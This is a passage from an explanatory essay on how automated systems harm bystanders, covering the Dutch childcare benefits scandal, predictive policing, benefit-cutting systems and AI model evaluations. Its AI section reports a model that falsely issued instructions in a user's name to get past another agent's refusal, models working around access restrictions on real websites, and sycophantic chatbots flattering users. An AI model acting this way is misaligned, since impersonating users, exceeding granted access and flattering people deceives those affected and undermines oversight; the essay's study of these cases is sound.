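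The case never went to trial. In December 2024 the two sides signed a *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), which paid the plaintiffs $105,000. According to the agreement, the checks at their homes "directly and substantially interfered" with their right to associate with their families, and the sheriff has ended the program for good. The sheriff also denies liability in it. The agreement is better described as a compromise with unusually strong language about harm to families, though Wilson (2024), writing in *Case Closed* for the Institute for Justice, which represented the plaintiffs, calls it an admission that the program violated the Constitution. No court ruled on whether the program was lawful as deputies carried it out.

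The lawsuit revealed internal documents. Wilson quotes an email in which a deputy said the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison", and a performance review in which another deputy took credit for helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses. Others living at those addresses presumably lost their homes too.

Nobody has measured how the families of listed people in Pasco fared compared with similar families. The computer scored more people than the analysts selected, so researchers could try matching listed people to unlisted people with similar scores, as Saunders and colleagues did in Chicago. The office logged its checks. Citations, evictions and school absences also leave records with a name or an address. The matching would be imperfect, because analysts may have picked people using intelligence that the score left out, but it could show whether the families in the newspaper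 were typical.

### Pupils near a killing and citizens near a deportation

Police action can also harm people who have no tie to the person targeted. Desmond Ang's *The Effects of Police Violence on Inner-City Students* (2021) compares Los Angeles high school students who lived near the site of a police killing with students who lived slightly farther away. The grades of those who lived close by fell and stayed lower for some time, and fewer of them finished high school or went to college. The harm was concentrated among Black and Hispanic students after police killings of Black or Hispanic people, and it was largest when the person killed was unarmed.

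The study cannot show how much a predictive program harms children nearby, because these killings did not result from an algorithm's decision and are far more severe than a patrol or a knock on the door. It does show that an effect on bystanders can be large enough to find in ordinary school records. The estimate may be too low, because the baseline was students a few streets away, who would also have heard about the killing.

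Distance is the wrong measure for a different kind of spillover. For example, Alsan and Yang found that Hispanic citizens claimed fewer food stamps under Secure Communities, the fingerprint-matching program described at the start. Whether a family was affected depended on its background and on whether its county had joined the program, so a buffer zone around each arrest would have left affected families both inside and outside it.

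The California survey mentioned earlier covers immigration enforcement in 2025, but it cannot separate the effect of any data system from the effects of raids, arrests or news reports. Researchers would need to know where and when immigration agents began using a particular tool, and whether benefit claims then fell more among the people who feared it than among their neighbors.

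## Benefit systems that wrongly accused parents

The Dutch tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed childcare benefits from more than 25,000 parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. At least 2,000 of their children spent time in foster care or institutions. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) can link benefit records to child protection records, so it could test whether the accusations led courts to intervene in more families. Few governments have tried to measure how faulty benefit systems affected the children of people who were wrongly accused.

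### What the risk model did and what people decided

The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare. From 2005 the government held parents responsible for the accuracy of their claims, which had previously been the responsibility of childcare providers. Officials came to treat even small administrative mistakes, including those made by a provider or childminder, as proof of fraud, according to the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025).

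From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model that learned from past claims. It scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model only selected claims for checking, and people wrote the rules for what happened next. CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) describes four of those rules.

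- Under the "all-or-nothing" rule, officials who found any fault, such as a missing signature, reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and fell €200 short on her own share of the fees could owe all €10,000.
- Under the "80/20" approach, officials treated whole groups of parents as suspects, on the assumption that about 80 percent were cheating. Innocent parents in those groups faced intensive checks too.
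- When officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused a repayment plan that fitted the parent's income.
- Until mid-2016, a "soft stop" let officials cut off payments for the current year before anyone had assessed the claim.

The timing suggests that these rules had more effect than the model on how much harm parents suffered. The problems began around 2004, years before the model existed. The number of victims whose cases CBS could date fell from 890 in 2015 to 530 in 2016 and 270 in 2018. CBS thinks a change in the recovery rules around 2016 probably contributed to the fall. The authority was still using the model during this period and didn't stop until 2020.

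The model may have had more influence on who became a victim. Of the victims, 29 percent were born in the Netherlands to two Dutch-born parents, compared with 78 percent of other recipients. Even after CBS accounted for income, age at the birth of the first child and a few other characteristics, applicants of Turkish or Surinamese origin had about nine times the odds of becoming victims. Officials also chose groups to investigate, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference came from the model.

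### Why counting placements does not show a cause

In October 2021, CBS estimated that 1,115 children of victims had lived outside the home under a child protection order since 2015. It updated the figure twice as more parents came forward. The minister then responsible for child protection sent parliament the second count in May 2022 (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2022) and gave the third in a letter that November (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2022).

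| Count published | Period covered | Children of registered victims | Placed outside the home | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2015 to 2020 | 49,235 | 1,115 | 2.3% |
| May 2022 | 2015 to 2021 | 59,805 | 1,675 | 2.8% |
| November 2022 | 2015 to June 2022 | 68,165 | 2,090 | 3.1% |

The share of registered children who had been placed rose, at least partly because each count covers a longer period. The minister incorrectly wrote that placements had risen in proportion to the number of registered children.

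All three counts miss some placements. CBS had no data from before 2015, and it could not count placements that parents had formally agreed to. Some parents agreed because officials threatened to go to court if they refused. A later justice ministry list, based on court authorizations, contains 3,532 children.

Even a complete count would not show how many placements the scandal caused, because some would probably have happened anyway. In the year before the authority first wronged them, 44 percent of victims had household incomes in the country's lowest fifth, compared with 11 percent of other recipients, and about half were single parents. Around 3 percent already had a child under a protection order, compared with less than 1 percent of other recipients' households.

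Some placements may also have come before the accusation. The ministry's list has no dates for either event, so nobody can use it to check which came first.

### Matching 4,100 families

CBS therefore looked for families that resembled the victims but had kept their benefits. The outcome it compared was a *child protection measure*, a court order that either puts a family under supervision or gives a guardian authority over the child. Some children with such an order live at home and others do not.

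The study had four steps.

1. CBS started with the more than 25,000 parents registered as victims on July 1, 2022. The agency handling compensation had fully reviewed about 7,500 of their files, and only those files had a usable date for the first wrongful decision.
2. It kept the 4,885 parents whose date fell between 2012 and 2018. Its child protection records ran from 2011 to 2021, and it needed one year before the decision and three years after it.
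3. It dropped about 16 percent of them, who had not received childcare benefit in the year of the decision or the five years before. This left 4,100.
4. For each of these parents, it chose one similar parent from about 1.26 million recipients who were not registered as victims.

To find similar parents, CBS estimated a *propensity score*, the probability that someone with given characteristics would become a victim. These characteristics included income, education, household type, use of mental health care, unpaid health insurance and whether the police had suspected anyone in the household of a crime. CBS measured all of them before the wrongful decision, because the scandal could have changed them afterward. It then matched each victim to the non-victim with the closest score, among people with the same origin, number of children and starting year. The two groups did not differ significantly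 on any of the characteristics used.

The table shows the share of households in which at least one child had a protection measure.

| | In the year before | At any time in the three years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.4 points |
| Matched families | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.3 points |

The second column covers three years and the first covers one, so the increases do not mean that measures became more common. In any single year, the share for victims stayed between 2.5 and 3 percent. The scandal's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.1 percentage points.

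The result would have been very different without matching. Among all other recipients, only about 1 percent of households had a measure in the three years. An analyst who compared the victims with them would have found a gap of 3 percentage points and attributed measures in about 750 of the 25,000 households to the scandal.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

An estimate near zero can still leave room for serious harm. When about 4 percent of each group has a measure, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 4,100 is

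√(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 4,100) ≈ 0.0043

The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 0.85 percentage points. Among 25,000 victims, that is roughly 210 households. If CBS had matched 5,000 victims to 5,000 other parents, the margin would have been about 0.8 points, or 190 households.

These numbers are large compared with the total. If 4 percent of the victims' households, or 1,000, had a measure, the scandal could have caused about one in five of those measures without the study detecting it. The before-and-after comparison is even less precise, with a standard error of 0.6 points that allows an increase of up to about 1.3 points, or some 320 households.

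A bigger study would reduce the margin only to a limited extent. CBS had plenty of potential matches, but even unlimited comparison families for each victim would have reduced the margin only to about 0.6 points, because the number of victims would have stayed the same. If all 25,000 victims had usable dates and many matches each, the margin would be about 0.24 points, still equal to 60 households.

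CBS's first summary left out this uncertainty. One heading stated that being a victim "does not raise the chance" of child protection measures, and the press release's headline made a similar claim. On January 30, 2023, CBS changed both to say that it had found no evidence that the scandal had, on average, led to more measures. The justice inspectorate recorded the changes in its *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* and adopted the new wording for its earlier publications, which had repeated the stronger claim.

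The old heading ruled out an extra 200 households, which the new one allows for. By the time the heading was corrected, the minister had already told parliament, in the November 2022 letter, that the scandal had not increased the chance of a measure. CBS left the text of its report unchanged, including a sentence in the conclusions saying that being a victim had on average not led to extra measures. The inspectorate itself later wrote that the comparison "showed" no average increase.

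In *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (Omtzigt) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Omtzigt and Weerwind, 2023), a written exchange in parliament, the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked how many children had been removed from home because of the scandal, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The minister, Franc Weerwind, replied that he could not say, because too few families in the CBS study had had a child removed to give a reliable figure. For the same reason, CBS had studied protection measures as a whole. Its results could therefore hide an increase in placements if supervision orders without a placement became less common.

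### Dates, debts and the wrong comparison families

Some of the study's other limits would also tend to make an effect look smaller than it was. For each victim, the study counted from the date the first wrongful correction entered the tax authority's system. The family may have felt nothing until a letter arrived, an appeal failed or a bailiff came to collect. If collection started two years after the recorded date, the family would have been living with the debt in only one of the three "after" years.

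CBS also did not know how much each parent had to repay, so a demand for €1,500 counted the same as one for €50,000. Suppose that one victim in ten owed enough to raise the chance of a measure by 5 percentage points, and that the other nine were unaffected. The average effect would be 0.5 points, well within the margin, even though 125 of the 25,000 households would have a court order because of the scandal. CBS looked separately at low-income families, single parents and people with a migration background and found no effect. But these groups are smaller, so the estimates are less precise than the overall result, and grouping parents this way does not identify those with the largest debts.

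The comparison group may have included some victims. CBS removed anyone registered as a victim and anyone living with one, a sensible guard against spillovers within the household, but many parents registered only after July 2022. If one in ten of the matched parents was an unregistered victim and the scandal raised the risk by 1 point, the estimated effect would be 0.9 points. That error is small compared with the margin. It is harder to tell whether the 7,500 fully reviewed cases were typical. The agency reviewed files roughly in the order in which parents applied. CBS found that reviewed and unreviewed victims had similar origins, but it could not compare their debts.

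Court orders are also a late and severe sign of trouble. *Welfare Reform* (2025) looked at earlier signs after a Danish law capped welfare payments, a political decision that involved no algorithm. It compared families on welfare when the government announced the reform with families who had been on welfare exactly one year earlier. Reports to child protection services rose by 2.7 percentage points, according to an estimate the researchers had scaled up, and the children were less happy at school. The reports mostly concerned children's behavior, poor care or conflict at home, and the increase was especially large among single parents.

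A planned cut in benefits differs from a sudden demand for money with an accusation of fraud, so the Danish figure cannot simply replace the Dutch one. But it shows that losing benefits can affect children in ways that a study of court orders could miss. CBS suggested further research on stress, health, relationships and finances. Child protection reports and school records would be good places to start, because they would include outcomes for far more families and the margin would be smaller relative to the number affected.

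### Twenty families, reconstructed one by one

The inspectorate followed the CBS study with an investigation of individual cases, *Het kind van de rekening* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2023). It started from a list of 2,794 victims who had dealt with the Child Protection Board, the agency that investigates serious concerns about children. From this list it selected families from different regions and backgrounds who agreed to take part. For twenty families, inspectors read the files and interviewed parents, staff and, in a few cases, the young people. They reconstructed what had happened between the first demand for repayment and the court order.

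In 17 of the 20 families, the consequences of the scandal had played a small to large part in the events leading to the order. At least 14 families had already been vulnerable, for example because of a difficult divorce or a parent's mental illness. Money was never the only reason for an order, and the inspectorate did not establish whether the scandal had directly caused any of the orders.

The interviews also show how the harm spread. Most families could never have repaid the debt, and the tax authority withheld other benefits to recover it. Many came to depend on relatives, friends and food banks, so people outside the household bore part of the loss, like the grandmother who lent money in the invented example at the start. Parents had less time and energy for their children. Some no longer trusted any government agency, and help stalled when it might have kept a case out of court.

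The inspectorate found no sign that child protection workers held the fraud accusation against the parents. Their mistake was that they often did not know how large the debts were or how the debts were worsening a family's other problems. The accusation still harmed the children indirectly, because it kept their parents from getting an affordable repayment plan. The harm to these families seems to have come mainly from money problems and stress, rather than from one agency acting on another's records.

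### The Hamer commission's stronger conclusion

The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a government-appointed commission chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, went further in *Erfenis van onrecht*, concluding that the wrongful demands had played a large part in the families' problems and therefore in the placements. It interviewed 35 children, many of them adults by then, and 64 parents, and had 74 children's files analyzed. It also spoke to youth care workers, officials and other experts.

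The commission sorted families by their situation before the first demand. About a quarter had no significant problems, and child protection would very probably never have become involved with them. In slightly more than a quarter, the parents had been coping with existing problems until the debt made them unmanageable. A similar share already had severe problems such as addiction or violence, and the commission found it hard to say whether a placement would have happened anyway in these families. The rest fit none of these groups, some because there was too little information and a few because the placement had come before the demand.

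These findings are strong evidence that the scandal led to some placements, but much weaker evidence of how many. The commission invited people largely from a list of families with court-ordered placements, and those who took part chose to do so. Parents who believe they lost their children because of the tax authority have more reason to come forward than parents who see other causes. The interviews also took place years later, when the scandal was widely known and parents could use it to explain events that had once seemed incomprehensible.

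Court files can understate the role of debt. *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Justitie en Veiligheid, van Financiën* (Het kabinet, 2025), the government's response to the commission, summarizes a study of court files by the Dutch judiciary. Debt was never the sole reason for a placement in those files, but the researchers could not tell from them the order in which a family's problems arose. If a caseworker never asked about money, a file may describe a parent's depression and leave out the debt that caused it.

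### How both kinds of evidence can be right

The interviews and the matched comparison do not necessarily conflict. Suppose 1,000 of the 25,000 households had a protection measure, and 150 of those 1,000 would not have had one without the scandal. The scandal would then have raised the share of households with a measure by 0.6 percentage points, which is probably too small an increase for the CBS study to detect.

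Suppose inspectors choose 20 of the 1,000 households at random. On average, three of them have a measure only because of the scandal. In the other 17, debt may still have made the family's problems worse, and an investigator would be right to record that it played a part. A finding that the scandal played a role in 17 of 20 cases is therefore compatible with almost any effect that CBS could not rule out, including a small one.

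If the groups are alike in every important respect and the effect is large enough to detect, matching can estimate how many extra families had a protection measure, but not which families they were. Interviews can show how a debt led to a court order in a particular family and what officials failed to notice along the way. But the inspectorate studied only families with a protection measure. Without similar families who received the same demands and avoided one, nobody can say how often the same events end in court.

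The interviews are also the only source here for much of what the children experienced. Some told the commission that they had not known why they were sent away and had thought that their parents no longer wanted them or that the placement was their own fault. Some had blamed their parents for the debts and felt guilty when they learned that there had been no fraud. Others lost contact with siblings. A CBS count includes only protection measures in such families, so it misses any harm to a child who stayed at home with a parent who had stopped working and dreaded the next bailiff.

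In June 2025 the Dutch government acknowledged that the state had caused the placed children additional harm, and promised to prepare an apology. That acknowledgement did not require an estimate of the number of extra placements, but an agency deciding how much to spend on preventing wrongful demands needs one. For the Netherlands, the number is somewhere between zero and a few hundred households, and the evidence from individual families makes zero very unlikely.

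### Child benefit and British travel records

The British tax authority, HMRC, made a different kind of mistake in 2025, when it used travel records to look for parents who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit. The program matched databases and made no predictions. Parents who appeared to have flown out and not returned could lose the payment, even if the records just lacked their return journey.

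According to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, the tax authority HMRC suspended 23,794 payments and later confirmed that 59 percent of the claims, or about 14,000, were eligible. Some of the others may also have been eligible, because a parent who does not answer a letter may still be entitled to the money. HMRC had dropped a check against employment records it already held, which could have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain.

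A family with two children receives about £43 a week in child benefit, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £350 short. HMRC can repay the money later, but that doesn't undo a missed meal or a late rent payment. Some parents will have borrowed from relatives or used savings, and for others the delay may have made little difference. We can't tell how common each outcome was from the number of suspensions alone.

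The audit office also found that HMRC's measures of the program's performance focused on compliance. Such measures can track how much money HMRC stopped paying to people who were not entitled to it, but not what happened to the families whose payments it stopped by mistake. No published study appears to examine the effects on the children, and even the number of children involved has to be estimated.

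HMRC could still find out, because it knows when it stopped and restarted each payment, and the claims name the children. Researchers could survey families whose payments stopped by mistake and compare them with families who made similar trips but whose return was recorded correctly. If travel records went missing mostly by chance, the two groups would be much more alike than the Dutch victims and other benefit recipients were before matching. Researchers would have to check this, since records may be less complete for some routes, and the people who travel by those routes may also differ in other ways.

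### Lost paperwork in Indiana and false fraud findings in Michigan

A system can cut off families' benefits without accusing them of anything. From 2007, Indiana moved much of the work of its local benefit offices to call centers, online forms and a central document-processing service, run by IBM. The system did not use risk scores. People could lose benefits because a document went missing or they didn't complete a step in time, and they no longer had a caseworker who knew them and could fix the problem.

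The state switched about two-thirds of its counties to the new system, at different times, before it abandoned the project. The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer used this staggered rollout to compare counties with and without the system. One year after a county switched, enrollment in food stamps was 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Enrollment was 24 percent lower in cash assistance for families with children and 4 percent lower in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

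The evidence is weaker than it would be if the state had randomized the order of the counties, but the comparison between counties accounts for the recession that began during the rollout. The fall is larger than the drop of about one in ten that Alsan and Yang found among Hispanic citizen households under Secure Communities, although the cause in Indiana was paperwork rather than fear.

Wu and Meyer found that people who lost benefits they already had under the system tended to be needier, while those whom the process kept from enrolling tended to be less needy. An average over both groups would hide this difference, which matters for children because food stamps support a whole household, and a family that loses them has usually built its budget around them. But enrollment figures do not show whether the children ate less, or whether relatives and food banks made up for the loss.

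Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. The system searched for discrepancies in their records and could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of these fully automated findings and concluded that around 93 percent were wrong. Penalties could reach four times the benefit amount, and the state collected them by taking wages and tax refunds. Seizing a couple's joint tax refund takes money from both partners, even if only one was accused.

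## What tests of AI models measure about people other than the user

The automated systems described so far each do one job, such as matching travel records or scoring a family. General AI models such as Claude and GPT handle many kinds of requests, from writing code to giving advice about a marriage. These requests often involve no decision subject, so the bystanders are everyone affected except the user. If a wife describes a quarrel with her husband to a chatbot, for example, he is a bystander.

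Developers test AI models before release and publish many of the results in a document called a *system card*. Some tests concern harm to bystanders, but these mostly score what the model says and does, not what happened to anyone afterward.

### How an alignment evaluation works

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves as its developer and the public would want. Testers usually examine one model in one conversation or task at a time. They give it a request, keep a transcript of what it does and grade the transcript. If g_j is the grade for transcript j, the model's score over m transcripts is

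S = (1/m) Σ g_j

Events after a conversation ends cannot change this score. If a model advises a user to cut off her sister, the score reflects the effect on the sister only if the grading instructions cover people like her, and then only as far as the grader can guess what that effect would be.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a large automated test of this kind. An investigator model plays the user, and often the surrounding software, in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. A separate judge model scores each session on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which scenarios the testers chose. A score for harm to bystanders would therefore show whether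 one model treats them better than another, but not how many people either model harms in use.

### Tests in which someone else is at risk

The same system card covers several tests in which the person at risk can be someone other than the user.

| Test | Who could be harmed | What the testers score |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Depends on the area, for example the target of violence | Whether the reply helps with the harm |
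| Conversations about tracking and surveillance | The person being tracked | The model's side of a conversation with a simulated user |
| Conversations about child safety | Children | The same |
| Influence campaigns run by the model | The campaign's audience | Performance against simulated targets |
| Monitoring of Anthropic's own use of the model | Colleagues, owners of other computer systems | Real actions flagged by a monitoring program |

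In the first four tests, the bystanders are imaginary. For the conversations, experts describe a user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The influence test comes closer to measuring an effect on other people because it scores how well a version of the model without safeguards performs against its targets. Those targets are also simulated, which is partly why Anthropic calls the result inconclusive.

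Overall scores also combine harm to users with harm to others. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 94.7 percent of the harmful single requests, compared with 96.3 percent for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from requests about illegal drugs, which usually put the user most at risk, and a smaller part came from requests about targeted violence, which put someone else most at risk. The overall rate would be the same if those proportions were reversed.

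Tracking and surveillance is probably the clearest case of harm to a bystander. Mythos 5.1 did worse on tests of it than Mythos 5, though the website's instructions helped close the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also reports a decline compared with Opus 5. If a man asks a chatbot to find his former partner's address, these tests measure how willing the model is to help him, but not how many people are found this way.

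OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, misbehaves in realistic work environments and exchanges messages with other AI agents when it should not. OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than an earlier model to requests for help with violent attacks or fraud. Fraud harms people other than the user, but this result, like the others, describes the model's behavior rather than the harm to those people.

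The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* focuses on catastrophic harm. A small harm could occur in many households and still have little bearing on its conclusions.

Monitoring real use is the only test in the table that can detect effects on real people. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. A second AI agent refused to post it without direct orders from the user, so Fable 5.1 started another agent and gave it instructions in the user's name, falsely saying that the user had written the review. A safeguard blocked the attempt. Otherwise, whoever received the review would have believed that a person wrote it.

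Other actions reached the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

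Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported on July 30 and September 9. Nobody intended the actions, so the websites' owners were bystanders whom no test was designed to include.

### Flattering advice and the other side of a quarrel

Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel don't want to hurt anyone, so tests for malicious requests will miss any harm these conversations do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

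Researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top commenter on each post had judged the writer to be at fault. The models had to answer with only a verdict, and they cleared the writer in 51 percent of cases on average. This test gives some weight to the other party because the Reddit verdict roughly represents that party's interests, although the commenters had heard only the writer's side. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

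Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomized experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an AI reply saying they were right or wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behavior either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

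Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how strongly they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change their behavior. The table shows the difference in these ratings between the flattering and critical chatbots, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (about 62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
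| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The second experiment better reflects ordinary use, and its effect on willingness to make amends is a third as large as the first's. Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot or a group that used no chatbot. The half-point gap could exist because flattery made people less willing to make amends, because criticism made them more willing, or both. It may therefore overstate the harm of flattery compared with no advice.

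The participants also reported what they intended to do, not whether they apologized, and the researchers didn't contact the friend, relative or partner on the other side of the quarrel. That person was not necessarily worse off, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

In the transcripts, the flattering chatbot was less likely than the critical one to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Developers could easily add a check for this to their existing tests, because it requires only the model's replies. It would not show whether the user then treated the other person any better.

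In both experiments, users rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore count flattery as an improvement even if it prolonged users' quarrels.

Both people in a quarrel may also ask a chatbot, which is a form of interference. Suppose each of two partners has a 50 percent chance of apologizing after balanced advice and a 45 percent chance after flattery, independently of the other, and the quarrel continues if neither apologizes. It continues in 25 percent of cases if both get balanced advice (0.5 × 0.5), 27.5 percent if one gets flattery (0.55 × 0.5) and about 30 percent if both do (0.55 × 0.55). An experiment that gave flattering advice to only one partner in each couple would measure less than half the effect of giving it to both.

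*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral chatbot that the earlier experiments lacked. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Participants generally preferred asking close friends and family for advice over asking AI, but the flattering chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

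People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it, which seemed to explain more of the change than any increase in certainty did. If a daughter turns to a chatbot instead of her mother, measuring the daughter's preferences cannot show whether the mother misses their conversations or is glad to have fewer of them.

### Companions and the people they might replace

Trials of chatbot companionship usually measure whether the user becomes less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) found that users did. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them a type of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialized less, but the researchers had not randomized usage, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Both studies measured outcomes only for the users.

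In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for a related problem, whether ChatGPT's replies break its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. Another AI model grades the replies, so the test does not measure whether users spend more time with their families.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the main services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

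Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. The p-value of 0.03 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be very small. This group also reported seeing people in person more often, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8 percent of the group described turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

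The results rely on self-reports by people who knew which group they were in. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group, but the estimates were similar after the researchers corrected for this. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out many of the people who depend on AI most.

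Participants recruited online from across the country are unlikely to know one another, so the comparison is probably not contaminated. However, the trial did not measure effects on bystanders. A colleague interrupted with a question may enjoy the conversation or lose ten minutes of work. The trial found no significant change in participants' working time, but did not ask their colleagues about theirs. Meeting in person necessarily involves another person, so if a user has dinner with a friend more often, the friend also has more company, unless she gives up dinner with someone else to be there.

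One person giving up AI may also have a different effect from everyone giving it up, as in the study of students who valued TikTok only while others used it. A user's friends might be more eager to talk if they had given up AI too, or they might be too busy with work that AI used to do for them.

A large survey can show who uses AI companions, but not how the companions affect users' relationships. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

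The link could arise even if companions had no effect on loneliness. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely people and 26 percent of the others use an AI companion, which makes 332 users, close to Gallup's one in three. About 45 percent of the users are lonely (150 of 332), compared with 22 percent of non-users (150 of 668).

About 93 percent of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Gallup surveyed the young people themselves, so the results don't show whether those friends or their parents noticed any change.

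### Including other people in the test

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided evaluation into three layers: what a model can do and what it produces, what happens when people use it, and its effects on society, the economy and the environment. They found that most existing evaluations belonged to the first layer.

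The experiments on flattery and loneliness belong mainly to the second layer. A user's husband or sister does not fit neatly into either of the broader layers, which cover the user and society as a whole. This may be one reason researchers so rarely measure effects on such people.

Zhao and colleagues argue that developers should judge AI assistants partly by how they affect people's opportunities to connect and work together. Some workplace experiments already measure part of this. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned professionals at Procter & Gamble to work with or without AI, either alone or in pairs. This design can show how AI changes a pair's work, but it does not measure effects on coworkers who had no part in the task, because both members of a pair with AI were users.

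Researchers could adapt the two-stage design used for the school mailings in Philadelphia. They would randomly select some of the couples in a trial, then randomly choose one partner in each of those couples to use a less flattering assistant for a month. Everyone else would keep the usual one. Researchers would ask both partners, separately, about quarrels, apologies and time spent together. The other partner in each selected couple is the bystander, and comparing these bystanders with people in the unselected couples would measure the spillover. The researchers should leave out couples with a history of violence, since questions about a quarrel could put someone in danger.

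Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group. If the effect on spouses were half the 0.10 that Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness among users, the trial would need 16/0.05², or 6,400, couples per group. Surveying the same people several times would reduce this number, but the trial would still be far larger than most studies of chatbots.

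A developer might reply that it cannot observe bystanders. Before release, a model has no real users and so usually no real bystanders. After release, the company may know little about a user's family, and contacting a husband about what his wife told a chatbot would seriously breach her privacy. On this view, developers should test the model's behavior before release and rely on monitoring afterward to find harm to other people.

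Monitoring works better for some harms than others. When a model submits a form on a government website, the company's logs can record what it did, and the company can tell the agency, as Anthropic did. When a model gives advice, the log ends with the advice. If the user's husband later moves out, the company learns of it only if she returns to the chatbot and mentions it, and then it has only her account.

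Monitoring also lacks a comparison group. A company that found 10,000 separations in its logs would not know how many of the couples would have separated anyway, just as a count of Dutch foster placements could not show how many the benefits scandal caused. To find out, the company could randomly choose which households get a new version of its model first, then survey users and their partners in both groups if both partners had agreed to take part.

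Outside researchers can run similar studies without access to a company's logs. Zhao and colleagues used paid volunteers and a browser extension, and a future trial could ask each volunteer to bring a friend.

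## Adding up harm without missing people or counting them twice

A trial that surveys users and their partners produces a separate result for each group, and anyone deciding whether to keep an AI system has to combine the results. One way to do this is with a *harm account*, which lists the people the system affects, how much it affects each of them, the evidence for each figure and how the figures add up.

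Let Y_j be the harm to person j over a fixed period, such as months of hardship in a year. The total is

H = Σ_j w_j E[Y_j(system) − Y_j(alternative)]

To calculate total harm, we estimate how much worse off each person j would be on average with the system than with some alternative, multiply each estimate by a weight w_j, and add up the results. Y_j(system) is what happens to person j when the agency runs the system on everyone, so it includes harm from a partner being flagged as well as harm from being flagged themselves.

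Most evaluations cover only the decision subjects, a group we can call S:

H_S = Σ_{j in S} w_j E[Y_j(system) − Y_j(alternative)]

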